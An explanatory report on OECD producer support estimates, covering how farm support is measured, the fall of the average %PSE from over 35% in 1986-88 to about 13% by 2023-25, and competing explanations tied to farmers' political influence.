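# OECD producer support estimates and the long decline of farm support

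## Farm support and the question in dispute

Agricultural support is money that farmers receive because of government policy, beyond what they would earn by selling at world prices. Governments pay some of it directly. Much of it never appears in a government budget, because tariffs and guaranteed prices raise food prices and consumers pay the difference. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, has estimated these transfers since the late 1980s. Its newest annual survey, *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026), covers 56 countries and puts total support in 2025 at more than USD 950 billion, a new high.

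Most of the argument is about a narrower number, the percentage producer support estimate (%PSE). Roughly, it is the number of dollars in every 100 farmers receive that come from policy. The producer support estimate is the amount that policy transfers each year from consumers and taxpayers to individual farmers. The %PSE is that amount as a percentage of gross farm receipts, which are the value of farm production at domestic farm-gate prices plus budgetary payments to farmers.

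### How governments support farmers, and who pays

An import tariff taxes foreign produce at the border, so farmers at home can charge more before buyers switch to imports. Consumers pay the higher price on both home-grown and imported produce. Farmers collect the extra on what they sell at home, and the government collects the tariff on imports. The OECD calls the farmers' part market price support and measures it by the gap between the domestic price and the border price, which is the import or export price of the same product adjusted to the farm gate.

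Guaranteed prices can also hold the domestic price above the border price. The state sets a minimum price and buys whatever the market will not absorb at that price. Consumers pay more in shops, and taxpayers pay to buy and store the surplus. In the United States, farmers received the guarantee as a loan against their crop, and if prices fell, they could hand over the crop instead of repaying. *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005) traces the surpluses that filled government warehouses after the Second World War to this arrangement. A guaranteed price above the border price usually needs a tariff or quota as well, because otherwise imports would come in to be sold at the higher price.

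Taxpayers pay for input subsidies, which make fertiliser, fuel, machinery or farm buildings cheaper for farmers. The government either pays part of the cost or gives up tax on these inputs. The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) cites modelling from 2001 in which only 25% of input support became additional farm income, and part of the rest went to the companies that sell the inputs.

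Direct payments also come from taxpayers, and they differ in what a farmer must do to get them. Some governments pay per tonne of output, or per hectare or animal currently on the farm. Others pay according to what a farm grew or kept in some past reference period. Payments that do not depend on what or how much the farmer now produces are called decoupled payments. The United States moved a large part of its support into this form with the farm act of 1996. Over the previous three decades, Congress had gradually replaced high price supports with income payments (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). According to OECD figures, payments based on historical entitlements made up about 22% of producer support across the OECD in 2020-22.

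Policy can also transfer money from farmers to consumers, as export bans and export taxes do by holding domestic prices below the border price. The OECD estimates this implicit tax at USD 179 billion a year in 2022-24, with India accounting for 83% of it. The %PSE is a net figure, so the tax is subtracted from the support that farmers receive.

Who pays for farm support probably affects its politics. Few shoppers know what a butter tariff costs them, whereas ministers have to defend payments to farmers in the budget. In the OECD countries, the net cost of farm policy to consumers fell from 18.1% of their spending on farm products, valued at the farm gate, in the early 2000s to 1.9% in 2022-24. The second figure somewhat overstates the fall because it subtracts American food assistance to poor households. Market price support is still the largest category of producer support in the OECD area,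 but a larger share of the support that remains now comes from government budgets, where voters could see it.

### How far farming has shrunk

The United States began its main farm programmes with the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, when about a quarter of Americans lived on farms. The farm population figures below come from Effland and Dimitri, and the other figures come from Dimitri and colleagues.

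| Year | Share of workforce in agriculture | Agriculture's share of GDP | Share of population on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% | 25% |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% | 17% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 2000-02 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1% |

In a separate series, from Wang, Hoppe and colleagues' *Farm Labor, Human Capital, and Agricultural Productivity in the United States* (2022), the farm sector's share of total employment fell from 12.2% in 1950 to 1.6% in 2017. More recently, the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service put agriculture, fishing and forestry together at 0.88% of private-sector jobs, though this figure uses a different base from the older ones.

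US farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2017 while total hours of farm labour fell by 83%, as Wang and colleagues report. Machinery, chemicals and better seed and livestock replaced much of the labour, and the rest of the economy grew faster than demand for food. Other rich countries followed the same pattern. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, describe a marked decline of agriculture across the developed world and put the sector at about 3% of global GDP in the mid-2000s.

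The OECD series starts in 1986, when most of the decline in farming's share of national output and employment was over, at least in the United States. By 1970 American farming had already lost about two-thirds of the share of GDP it held in 1945, and three-quarters of its share of the workforce.

### The puzzle

According to the OECD, support from farm policy made up more than 35% of gross farm receipts on average across the OECD in 1986-88. The share was about 13% in 2022-24, and ABC Color's *OCDE* (2026), a press account of the newest edition, gives slightly under 13% for 2023-25.

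When support made up 35% of receipts, farmers took in about 54% more than the same output would have earned without the transfers. At 13%, they took in about 15% more. That is a large fall, but few other industries of this size could expect even the lower rate of support. Support also varies widely around the average. ABC Color lists 8% for the United States, 17.4% for the European Union, more than 35% for Japan and 52% for Iceland.

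A shrinking farm sector does not by itself lower the %PSE, because the denominator is farm receipts, not GDP. If farming halves relative to the economy and its support halves too, the %PSE stays the same. A fall therefore means that each dollar of farm receipts contains less support than before, in addition to whatever the economy saves because farming is a smaller part of it. Explaining that fall takes more than arithmetic, and the explanation must also cover why the %PSE stopped well short of zero.

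### Three readings

On the persistence reading, farmers kept political influence that no longer depended on their economic weight. Much of the case for this reading comes from Anderson and colleagues, who call agricultural policy in developed countries "disproportionately important" relative to the sector's small share of output and jobs. Their examples are the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy, which still took 40% of the EU budget when they wrote, and the EU's apparent willingness to let a round of world trade talks collapse over farm reform. The budget figure is less striking than it sounds, since the EU budget is small compared with its member states' budgets. The trade talks are the better example because the EU was risking gains for much larger industries.

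If this reading is right, support should level off at some rate above zero and recover when farmers are in trouble. There are slight signs of this in recent years. The OECD finds that since 2023 support has grown faster than production, contrary to the trend of past decades. In OECD countries, the increase came mainly from government budgets, and a significant part of it was one-off disaster aid. But two years is a short record, disaster aid can lapse, and the three-year OECD average has not visibly risen.

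On the lag reading, farmers' influence declines with their economic weight, but decades later. Farm ministries, farm unions, rural constituencies and farm laws could explain the delay, because they date from a time when a large part of the electorate lived on the land and do not disappear as soon as farming mechanizes. If this reading is right, support will keep falling with the sector's economic share and level off only if that share does. A long plateau at 13% or a lasting recovery would count against it.

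The history before 1986 is awkward for the simplest version of the lag reading, in which protection holds steady and then declines. Anderson and colleagues note that farm protection in rich countries rose between the 1950s and the early 1980s, the decades when farmers were leaving the land fastest. A defender of the lag reading can reply that governments were using support to ease the exodus and were bound to withdraw it once the exodus was over. That may be so, but it adds a second mechanism to the theory. A lag of unstated length can also fit almost any series, so the reading is testable only if it specifies roughly how long the delay is. In the American figures, the delay between the steep fall in farming's weight and the turn in support appears to be about forty years.

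The price reading is that the fall in the %PSE mostly reflects world prices and so reveals little about influence in either direction. If a government guarantees wheat farmers 150 dollars a tonne while the border price is 100, policy supplies 50 of the 150, or 33%. If the border price then rises to 130 and the guarantee stays the same, policy supplies 20 of the 150, or 13%, even though the policy has not changed. The OECD warns that market developments, including exchange rate movements, can change market price support without any change of policy.

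The size of this effect depends on the policy instrument. A tariff of 50% of the import price keeps the domestic price at one and a half times the border price, even when the border price changes, so policy's share of receipts stays at a third. A fixed cash payment behaves more like the guarantee. A farm with 80 dollars of sales and a 20-dollar payment gets 20% of its receipts from policy, and if its sales rise to 120 dollars, the share drops to 14%. The OECD's explanation of the recent decline largely resembles the fixed-payment case. Support in current dollars was somewhat higher in the OECD countries in 2020-24 than in the decade before, but the value of production grew faster.

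If the price reading is right, the %PSE should rise and fall with world prices even when policy doesn't change. A long slump in world prices is therefore the most useful test. In a slump, the price reading predicts that the %PSE will climb back under the old laws, the persistence reading that governments will also pass new aid, and the lag reading that they will let farmers take most of the loss. The readings can be mixed, and world prices probably explain some of the fall but not all of it. A price-driven fall is also compatible with persistence, because the %PSE would look much as it does if farmers had successfully defended every programme while rising prices made the programmes matter less.

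The difference matters for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces their participation. If farmers kept their influence after machines took over most of their work, that is some evidence that a group can stay politically influential after it loses its economic usefulness. Under the lag reading, their influence lasted only a few decades longer, and under the price reading, we cannot tell from the series which of these happened.

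### Receiving transfers and having influence

All three readings assume that support reflects influence, but it does so imperfectly. The %PSE measures money transferred because of policy, whereas influence is the ability to get the policy one wants when others want something else. The two can diverge in several ways.

Farm support may not stay with the people who nominally receive it. According to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025), the forms of support that distort markets most (market price support, payments per unit of output and unrestricted input subsidies) mainly benefit large producers, and only a small share raises farm incomes. A high %PSE could therefore reflect the influence of fertiliser companies, or of a few thousand big farms, more than that of farmers as a class.

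Governments may also support farmers without pressure from a farm lobby. According to Anderson and colleagues, policymakers cited national food security to justify their trade measures during the food price spikes after 2008, and many of those measures protected consumers. Voters may like the countryside or worry about depending on imports. A small sector is also cheap to support, so a programme can survive because nobody gains much by attacking it. Poverty has become a weak explanation for American farm support. Farm households once earned less than the national average, but by 2002 they earned nearly USD 8,000 more, and 93% of them had off-farm income.

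Conditions on payments also make it harder to judge farmers' political influence from the support they receive. In 2022-24, 23% of support across the 54 countries that the OECD then covered came with requirements about how to farm, up from 12% in 2000-02. A farmer who keeps a payment by accepting rules he would have voted against still gets the money but has lost some influence over policy.

Being numerous does not guarantee farmers influence either. Anderson and colleagues point out that many developing countries, where farmers are far more numerous, have taxed them more heavily than other producers. If transfers simply followed economic weight, one would expect the opposite. Either influence depends on something other than weight, such as how well a group can organise, or transfers are a poor measure of influence.

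Better evidence of farmers' influence would come from cases where a government tries to cut support, farmers resist, and one side gives way. Without such a conflict, a stable %PSE could mean either that farmers are strong or that their opponents are indifferent. If farmers fight a cut and lose, it is hard to argue that their influence is undiminished, even if the remaining payments are generous.

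## How the OECD calculates producer support

### Where the measure came from

In 1958 a panel of experts advising the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), suggested measuring farm protection by comparing what a country's farmers received with what the same output would have earned at world prices. Little came of the suggestion at the time, but Wolfe (2020), in *Yours Is Bigger than Mine!*, traces the OECD's method back to it.

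The agricultural economist Tim Josling turned the idea into a usable measure in two papers for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), in 1973 and 1975. His teacher Max Corden had shown how to express a tariff as an equivalent subsidy, the payment per tonne that would have the same effect on production. Josling applied this to real farm policies and called the result the producer subsidy equivalent. The FAO was more concerned with whether countries grew enough food, and developing countries disliked results that showed many of them taxing their farmers while publicly calling for higher output.

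By the early 1980s farmers in rich countries were producing surpluses, and the main grain exporters were spending billions of dollars subsidising exports to compete with one another. OECD ministers agreed in 1982 to work towards lower protection, and the organisation's staff adopted Josling's measure to compare policies across countries. According to Wolfe, finance ministers and the United States pushed the work forward, but many governments were slow to supply data because the estimates would expose the support that consumers paid through food prices. Canada and Australia agreed to go first. The main study came out in 1987, with estimates for seven economies in 1979-81, and ministers then asked for regular monitoring.

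In 1987 the OECD defined the producer subsidy equivalent (PSE) as the payment that would compensate farmers for the income they would lose if a policy ended. But according to the OECD's *Producer and Consumer Support Estimates*, a guide to the database for 1986-2003, the figures had measured transfers of money from the start. A dollar of transfers does not usually raise farm income by a dollar. The OECD changed the definition to match the figures in 1990 (Wolfe gives 1991), and in 1999 it renamed the measure the "producer support estimate", keeping the initials. According to *The PSE Manual* (OECD, 2010), a handbook on the method, the OECD chose the new name because policies that transfer the same amount can have different subsidy equivalents, and because some payments buy services from farmers instead of subsidising their crops.

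### Measuring the price gap

The OECD assumes that traders move goods until prices at home and abroad differ only by the cost of transport and processing. It attributes any remaining gap to policy.

price gap = domestic price − border price

If a country's farmers sell wheat at 150 dollars a tonne while the border price is 100 dollars, the price gap is 50 dollars a tonne. The OECD estimates this gap only when a policy such as a tariff, import quota, export subsidy or guaranteed price affects a product's price. It assumes a gap of zero for other products, as it did for most Australian and New Zealand produce in 2010.

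If the country is a net exporter of the product, the border price is normally the average value of a tonne loaded for export. If it is a net importer, the border price is the landed cost, including freight and insurance. Some products hardly cross the border, often because protection keeps imports out, so the OECD uses a price from elsewhere. In the 2010 OECD manual, the border price for Norwegian sheepmeat came from EU imports, for Norwegian wool from New Zealand farm prices, and for American beef from an Australian cattle price.

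A border price is rarely comparable with a farm price as it stands, because the product at the port may be of a different quality, has usually travelled, and may no longer be the thing that the farmer sold. The OECD therefore converts the border price into what it calls a reference price:

reference price = (border price × quality coefficient − marketing margin) × weight coefficient

The quality coefficient corrects for differences in quality between the goods a country trades and those it produces. Ukraine, for example, exported mostly cheap feed wheat, but about half its harvest was milling wheat, so the OECD raised the border price before comparing it with the domestic price. For most products, the OECD assumes the qualities match and makes no correction.

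The marketing margin covers processing, handling and transport between the farm and the border. For an exported product, the OECD subtracts all these costs. For an imported product, it adds the cost of moving the import from the port to the domestic wholesale market, and subtracts processing costs and the cost of moving produce from the farm to that market. It usually assumes the two transport costs cancel out, because reliable data on them are scarce.

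The weight coefficient converts the price of the traded product into a price for the farm product. A tonne of live cattle, for instance, yields about 0.53 tonnes of boneless beef. If boneless beef costs 4,000 dollars a tonne at the border, and processing and transport account for 400 of this, the reference price is (4,000 − 400) × 0.53, or 1,908 dollars per tonne of live animal. If farmers receive 2,500 dollars, the price gap is 592 dollars in their favour. Comparing the raw prices would wrongly suggest that policy was costing farmers 1,500 dollars a tonne.

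Sometimes there is no good farm price to compare. In the poultry and sugar industries, a single firm may own several stages of production, so much of the output is never sold at the farm gate. The OECD can then measure the gap at the wholesale level, but it must decide how much of the gap reaches the farmer. Suppose that the wholesale price is 200 a tonne, the border price 150 and the farm price 120. If the whole gap passes back to the farm, support is 50 a tonne. If policy raises the farm price only in the same proportion as the wholesale price, support is a quarter of the farm price, or 30. The OECD prefers the first assumption for competitive food chains and the second where processors are likely to keep part of the protection. With the same policy and prices, the second assumption gives an estimate of market price support 40% lower than the first.

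The OECD also treats negative price gaps differently from positive ones. If the domestic price is below the border price and no policy could be holding it down, the OECD assumes something else explains the gap and sets it to zero. Positive gaps can also contain effects unrelated to policy, but the OECD leaves those in, an inconsistency it acknowledges in its manual. The errors therefore do not cancel out, and the estimates are probably somewhat too high for countries where the rule applies often. In 2010 these included Brazil and China, each with about half a dozen exported products under the rule.

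### From the price gap to market price support

Market price support is the gap multiplied by everything farmers produce, less what farmers themselves contribute:

market price support = price gap × output − levies − excess feed cost

In the wheat example, this comes to 50 × 1,000, or 50,000 dollars, with nothing to deduct. The gap applies to exports as well as home sales. Consumers pay it on what they buy at home, and taxpayers cover it on exports, for example through export subsidies.

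Levies are charges that farmers pay as part of a price support scheme, such as the EU's former charge on dairy farmers who exceeded their milk quotas.

Excess feed cost arises because some farmers buy feed from other farmers. If a tariff raises the price of barley by 30 dollars a tonne and pig farmers use 400,000 tonnes of home-grown barley, they pay grain farmers an extra 12 million dollars. The OECD counts this money as support to grain farmers and deducts it from support to pig farmers, so it cancels out in the national total. If policy makes feed cheaper, the OECD adds the saving to pig farmers' support instead.

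The OECD estimates price gaps for only a selected set of products. It calculates market price support as a share of those products' receipts and applies the same share to the rest. For example, if the selected products bring in 70 million dollars and market price support makes up 14 million of that, or 20%, the OECD assumes 20% of the 30 million in receipts from other products is also support and adds 6 million. Before 1999 it extrapolated the whole %PSE this way, including direct payments, which it now records separately. Extrapolation will overstate support in a country that protects its main products heavily and leaves minor crops to the market.

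### From transfers to a percentage

The OECD then adds budgetary payments. It counts money from any ministry and any level of government, provided that farmers are the only or main beneficiaries. Tax concessions, cheap loans and debt relief also count, even though the government doesn't pay farmers directly.

Deciding which policies are specific to farming takes some judgement. A tax break for all small businesses does not count, however much farmers gain from it. Fuel tax relief for off-road machinery counts if the rules single out farming or if farmers are the main users. Special treatment of farmers in social security does not count, because the OECD has not been able to determine how much of the benefit is specific to primary agriculture.

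With market price support and budgetary payments in hand, the main indicators follow from four formulas:

PSE = market price support + budgetary payments

gross farm receipts = output × domestic farm-gate price + budgetary payments

%PSE = 100 × PSE ÷ gross farm receipts

nominal assistance coefficient = gross farm receipts ÷ (gross farm receipts − PSE) = 1 ÷ (1 − %PSE)

The last expression uses the %PSE as a fraction, so 37.5% becomes 0.375. Suppose the wheat farmers also receive $10,000 in government payments.

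| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap | 150 − 100 | 50 dollars a tonne |
| Market price support | 50 × 1,000 | 50,000 dollars |
| PSE | 50,000 + 10,000 | 60,000 dollars |
| Gross farm receipts | 150 × 1,000 + 10,000 | 160,000 dollars |
| %PSE | 60,000 ÷ 160,000 | 37.5% |
| Nominal assistance coefficient | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.375) | 1.6 |

The coefficient compares what farmers receive with what the same output would earn at border prices, here 160,000 dollars against 100,000. Support that makes up 37.5% of receipts therefore raises receipts by 60%. (The nominal rate of assistance, which historical studies tend to use, is a mark-up of this second kind.)

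The two scales diverge as support rises. A fall in the %PSE from 60% to 50% lowers the coefficient from 2.5 to 2, while a fall from 20% to 10% lowers it only from 1.25 to 1.11. A ten-point cut is a much larger loss for farmers in a heavily protected country like Iceland than for those in the European Union, at least relative to what they would earn without support.

To calculate the OECD average, the staff convert each country's figures into a common currency and add them up, so countries with large farm sectors affect the result most. The EU counts as one country throughout, but it grew from 12 members at the start of the series to 27 in 2007, so part of the average covers a changing group of farmers.

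### The payment categories

The OECD classifies support by the conditions under which farmers receive it, regardless of the government's stated purpose. A grant towards new equipment and a payment per hectare can both be meant to support conservation, but they give farmers different incentives to change what they do. The current categories date from 2007.

| Category | What the support depends on | Example |
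|---|---|---|
| A | Current output of a particular product | Market price support, or a payment per tonne |
| B | Use of inputs | Fertiliser subsidy, or a grant for farm buildings |
| C | Current area, animals, receipts or income, and the farmer must produce | Payment per hectare of crops |
| D | Past or fixed area, animals, receipts or income, and the farmer must still produce something | Payment on historical hectares, for working farms only |
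| E | Past or fixed area, animals, receipts or income, and the farmer need not produce | Payment on historical hectares, with no duty to farm |
| F | Something other than farm products | Taking land out of production for the long term |
| G | Unclear for lack of information | Aggregate spending that the OECD cannot divide up |

Category E contains the clearest cases of decoupled payments. Payments in category D are also based on past entitlements, but a farmer who stops farming loses them. A policy may meet several criteria, so the OECD checks them in a fixed order and classifies the policy by the first one that applies.

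Wolfe notes that as the outline of the WTO's farm agreement became clearer, governments began to fight over how the OECD classified their programmes, because they saw a connection between the classifications and the limits they might soon have to accept.

### Total support, and net or positive figures

The total support estimate (TSE) is broader than the PSE:

TSE = PSE + spending on general services + budgetary subsidies to food consumers

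General services benefit the sector as a whole, through agricultural research, colleges, inspection, infrastructure and public storage. The OECD separates them from producer support at the farm boundary, so it counts a grant for irrigation equipment on a farm in the PSE and public spending on a canal outside the farm under general services. It counts market price support in the total only once, through the PSE, although this support appears in both the consumer and producer accounts.

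In 2022-24, positive support across the 54 countries that the OECD then covered averaged USD 842 billion a year. Individual producers received USD 624 billion of this, general services about USD 112 billion and consumers about USD 105 billion. The OECD subtracts the implicit tax on farmers, USD 179 billion a year, to get a net PSE of USD 445 billion and a net TSE of USD 663 billion.

Positive support and the net PSE can give different pictures of the same country. A government that taxes rice growers by 10 billion dollars and supports sugar growers by the same amount has a net PSE of zero and positive support of 10 billion. Across the 54 countries, positive support was 12.6% of gross farm receipts in 2022-24, while the net PSE was about 9%. The two measures give similar averages for OECD members because India, which accounts for most of the implicit tax, is not a member. The net figure is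 a better guide to how policy treats farmers as a group, since the positive figure counts only the support that some farmers receive.

### The WTO's measure of domestic support

The WTO limits domestic support with a separate measure, the Aggregate Measurement of Support. Josling and Stefan Tangermann, another agricultural economist, had argued for trying a comprehensive indicator in trade talks because negotiators had struggled with the variety of farm policies. But governments could not be expected to commit to a number that changes with world prices and exchange rates, so the WTO's measure compares support prices with fixed reference prices from a base period. When the world price rises under an unchanged price guarantee, the OECD's gap shrinks but the WTO's stays the same. The WTO also exempts payments that have little or no effect on trade or production, and it covers tariffs and export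 subsidies under other commitments. Wolfe describes how the two measures diverged in Canada, which in 1995 abolished a subsidy on grain transport and compensated prairie landowners with a direct payment that initially cost more. The PSE rose, but the new payment was exempt from the WTO limit.

### Objections to the measure

Arie Oskam and Gerrit Meester questioned the PSE in their article "How useful is the PSE in determining agricultural support?", and Tangermann (2006) responded in *Food Policy*. Tangermann, who was by then at the OECD, had already addressed similar criticism in *Is the Concept of the Producer Support Estimate in Need of Revision?* (2005). Critics had called the PSE potentially misleading. Tangermann pointed out that people often interpret the results in ways the underlying concepts do not support, or look only at a few aggregate numbers, and that no other source offers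 internationally comparable figures on farm support.

The OECD has never offered the PSE as a measure of how far policies distort trade, so the complaint that it is a poor guide to distortion doesn't undermine its use in measuring what farmers obtain from governments. Anderson and Croser (2010), in *Novel Indicators of the Trade and Welfare Effects of Agricultural Distortions*, argue that averages like the PSE can be misleading about trade restrictions and economic losses, especially when support varies a lot between products, because the economic loss from a tariff rises roughly with the square of its rate. Two similar products with tariffs of 20% each have the same average as one with 40% and one with none, but the second arrangement causes about twice the loss. *Comparing the US Farm Bill with the European Common Agricultural Policy* simulates the effects of American and European crop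 policies on world markets with two different models, both of which rank the policies differently from the PSE. It also objects that the PSE omits some policy measures.

A transfer to farmers can raise their income by much less than its full value. In modelling cited by the OECD, farmers keep only $25 of every $100 of input support as additional income, partly because the additional crops cost money to grow. A decoupled payment, based on past entitlements, requires no spending by the farmer, so the OECD counts the full amount as additional income in its database guide. On these figures, if a government replaced $100 of fertiliser subsidy with a $40 decoupled payment, the PSE would fall by 60% and farmers would be $15 better off.

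The fall in the %PSE may therefore overstate what farmers have lost, since OECD governments have moved part of their support from prices to payments. The example is extreme because input subsidies were the least efficient form of support in the models, which are now about 25 years old. Moving from price support to decoupled payments would gain farmers less per dollar than in the example. Farmers who rent their land may also lose part of any payment to higher rents.

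Conditions on payments cause an error in the other direction. The OECD measures transfers gross, so if a farmer receives 100 dollars for looking after a wetland and spends 80 on the work, the PSE includes the full 100. As more support comes with requirements about how to farm, the same PSE probably means less profit. The OECD acknowledges in its manual that the indicators represent the effort governments make, before any losses on the way to farmers' incomes.

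Using world prices as the benchmark raises a harder problem, because support itself depresses those prices. The manual's short history of the PSE describes how subsidised surpluses pushed down world prices for temperate crops before the 1980s. If one small country abolished its support, its farmers would face the existing border price, but if every country did so, that price would rise. If it rose from 100 to 115 dollars a tonne in the wheat example, the 1,000 tonnes would earn 115,000 dollars without support, and policy would account for 28% of the farmers' 160,000 dollars, not 37.5%.

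The OECD justifies using the existing border price on the grounds that it is the price actually available to farmers and buyers in a given year. That is reasonable for judging one country's policy, but it complicates comparisons over time. Support was higher in the 1980s and probably depressed world prices more, so the early estimates are likely to be further above the joint-reform figure than the recent ones. Using the existing price also means that reforms in one country can lower the %PSE in another by raising the border price there. The assumption is least convincing for very large producers. When the OECD studied subsidies to aluminium and semiconductors, it did not try to measure price gaps. Wolfe reports that one reason was the size of China's market, which makes it hard to tell whether events there depress the world price. The OECD does estimate price gaps for China's farm sector,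 which is also very large.

Farming can maintain landscapes and reduce flooding, but gross farm receipts exclude these benefits because nobody buys them. Some people would add their value to the denominator, which would lower the %PSE. The OECD replies that farmers bear no additional cost for benefits that come with ordinary production, and that countries have no agreed values for these benefits or for the pollution that would have to be set against them. Government payments to farmers for environmental work are already in both the numerator and the denominator. The OECD's reply seems right to the extent that the %PSE is meant to describe the money farmers receive, rather than whether the public gets something worthwhile in return.

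For a study of political influence, the PSE's most serious omission is probably regulation. The PSE includes a rule only if a transfer comes with it, as with a production quota, which raises the price consumers pay. It therefore leaves out exemptions from environmental or labour law, which can save farmers a great deal of money, cost the budget nothing and attract little attention from voters. If farmers defeat a government plan to limit water pollution from farms, the PSE stays the same, but if they lose and the government pays part of the cost of complying, it goes up.

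## The OECD series from 1986 to 2025

The OECD usually reports the %PSE as a three-year average, which smooths out the effects of a single year's harvests and exchange rates. The last column of the table converts each average into a mark-up over border prices.

| Period | OECD average %PSE | Mark-up over border prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1986-88 | more than 35% | more than 54% |
| 2000-02 | 28% | 39% |
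| 2010-12 | 18% | 22% |
| 2022-24 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023-25 | slightly under 13% | just under 15% |

The three middle rows come from the OECD's 2025 survey. The last row comes from *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años* (Ruíz Simón, 2026), a press report on the 2026 edition.

The decline has been uneven. The mark-up shrank by 2% to 3% of its own level each year between 1986-88 and 2000-02, by nearly 6% a year over the following decade, and by about 3% a year from then until 2022-24. The fastest fall came in a decade of rising world food prices, as expected under the price reading. Even after the later slowdown, support was shrinking about as fast, in proportion to its level, as it had in the 1990s. The average up to 2022-24 therefore shows little sign of the levelling off expected under the persistence reading.

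Small differences between these figures mean little, because the OECD revises its estimates for earlier years as better data arrive and its membership has grown from 24 countries in 1986 to 38. South Korea, which joined after 1986, supports its farmers at more than three times the average rate. In Chile, which also joined after 1986, the most market-distorting forms of support make up less than 1% of receipts. But new members cannot explain most of the fall. In the United States, a member throughout, the %PSE dropped from nearly 20% at the start of the century to 8% in 2023-25.

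There has been no such collapse in current dollars. Total support in the OECD countries was 5% higher in 2020-24 than in the decade before the pandemic. But that total includes food aid to consumers, which the OECD reports grew by 45% over the same period. The OECD's percentages imply that the extra food aid came to roughly 20 billion dollars a year, enough to account for the whole increase. Support to farmers and to services for the sector therefore stayed about flat in current dollars, so it fell after inflation.

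### Support as a share of the economy

Across the 54 countries in the 2025 survey, total support fell by about a fifth as a share of GDP, from 1.1% in 2000-02 to 0.89% in 2022-24. Over the same years, positive support to producers fell by more than a third as a share of gross farm receipts, from 20% to 12.6%. One would expect the larger fall to be in the share of GDP, because farming tends to shrink relative to the rest of an economy.

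Two changes probably explain it. The emerging economies, where support exceeds 1.6% of GDP, now make up a larger part of the group's economy than in 2000, and total support includes food aid, which has grown. Support in the OECD countries alone must be below 0.89% of their GDP, since the emerging economies are so far above that level, and it has probably fallen faster than the combined figure.

Government spending on general services for the whole farm sector, such as research, inspection and infrastructure, has declined too. In the OECD countries it fell from about 5.5% of the value of farm production in 2000-02 to 3.5% in 2022-24. Producer support, which farmers receive individually, fell proportionally more, by half.

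### From higher prices to payments

The forms of support that distort markets most, which include all market price support, came to 95 billion dollars a year in the OECD countries in 2022-24, or 5.7% of gross farm receipts. Total producer support was 13% of receipts (the %PSE), so more than half of it now takes other forms, mainly payments based on land, animals, receipts or income.

The shift has gone further in some countries than on average. According to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026), market price support made up about 28% of producer support in the European Union in 2023-25 and 26% in the United Kingdom. The EU's overall %PSE was 17.4%, so its farmers got about 5% of their receipts from protected prices and more than 12% from public budgets. In the United States, the most distorting forms of support amount to less than 1% of receipts,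 so nearly all of its %PSE of 8% comes from other kinds of payment.

The change is slight outside the rich countries. Across all 54 countries, the most distorting forms made up 70% of positive producer support in 2000-02 and 66% in 2022-24. In the emerging economies they account for about four-fifths.

The shift from price support to budgetary payments makes the recent OECD figures easier to interpret as evidence of influence than the early ones. When most support came through prices, a movement in the exchange rate could add or remove billions without any change in policy. A budgetary payment usually changes because a government or parliament changed it, or because a programme responded to a bad year. However, price support can still affect the recent figures. The UK's %PSE fell from around 18-19% in 2017-21 to about 12-14% in 2022-25, and the OECD attributes part of the fluctuation to price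 support for livestock, especially beef and poultry, even though price support is only a quarter of the total.

Countries can move to payments without giving up support. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland have reduced their reliance on the most distorting forms of support more than any other countries in the 2025 survey, and all four still support their farmers at well over twice the OECD average.

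### Rice, sugar and milk

In 1986, government support made up 80% of rice producers' receipts, so farmers earned about five times what their crop would have sold for at border prices. Support for milk and sugar in the 1980s was between 70% and 80% of receipts.

By 2022-24 positive support for rice had fallen to 18% of receipts, and policies that hold rice prices below the border price took back about 6%. The OECD finds that support specific to milk has been negative every year since 2018, so policy now takes money from the world's dairy farmers on balance. Support for cotton rose, from very little in the 1980s to around 25% of receipts from the 2000s on. In the United States in 2002-05, cotton made up 2% of the value of farm production and received 22% of government payments to farmers.

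These falls overstate the drop in support for any particular group of farmers. The earliest data cover only OECD countries, while the recent figures include large producers such as China and India. The 1986 figure for rice therefore mainly reflects support in rich countries such as Japan, and adding countries that support rice less, or tax it, would have lowered the average even if no government had changed its policy. The OECD acknowledges this effect but does not estimate its size. It also attributes much of the reduction to trade negotiations and reforms and, for milk, to changes in market conditions.

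Averages for a product can also understate how much governments intervene. Net support for wheat across the 54 countries is near zero because some countries raise the wheat price and others lower it. Added together, the two kinds of transfer came to 13% of receipts in 2022-24.

### The spread between countries

The OECD average is close to the level of very few of its members.

| Country or group | %PSE in 2023-25 | Earlier value |
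|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 52% | |
| Norway, Switzerland, South Korea | above 40% | |
| Japan | above 35% | |
| European Union | 17.4% | just under 30% in 2000-02 |
| China | 13.5% | about 5% in 2000-02 |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 18-19% in 2017-21 |
| OECD average | slightly under 13% | 28% in 2000-02 |
| United States | 8% | nearly 20% around 2000 |
| Australia, New Zealand | near zero | |

Icelandic farmers take in about twice what their output would earn at border prices, and American farmers take in about 9% more than theirs would. Support in Japan is now roughly at the OECD average for 1986-88. Apart from Japan and perhaps South Korea, the countries with the highest support have small farm sectors, so they have little effect on the OECD average, which weights countries by the size of their farming. The United States has a large effect and, according to Ruíz Simón, largely explains why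 the average is so far below the European figure.

Of the two largest members, the American %PSE has fallen by around 60% since the start of the century and the European one by around 40%. In Argentina, Viet Nam and India, policy taxes farmers on balance, and the %PSE was between −11% and −15% in 2022-24, below the OECD's range.

This spread makes it hard to treat the 13% average as a floor. If farmers in rich countries had kept a stable amount of influence after losing their economic weight, the same influence would have to yield half of receipts in Iceland and almost nothing in New Zealand. A decline towards zero does not describe the group well either, since several members are still far from it. The average could stop falling because American support stopped falling, even if support in Japan and Norway had not stabilised.

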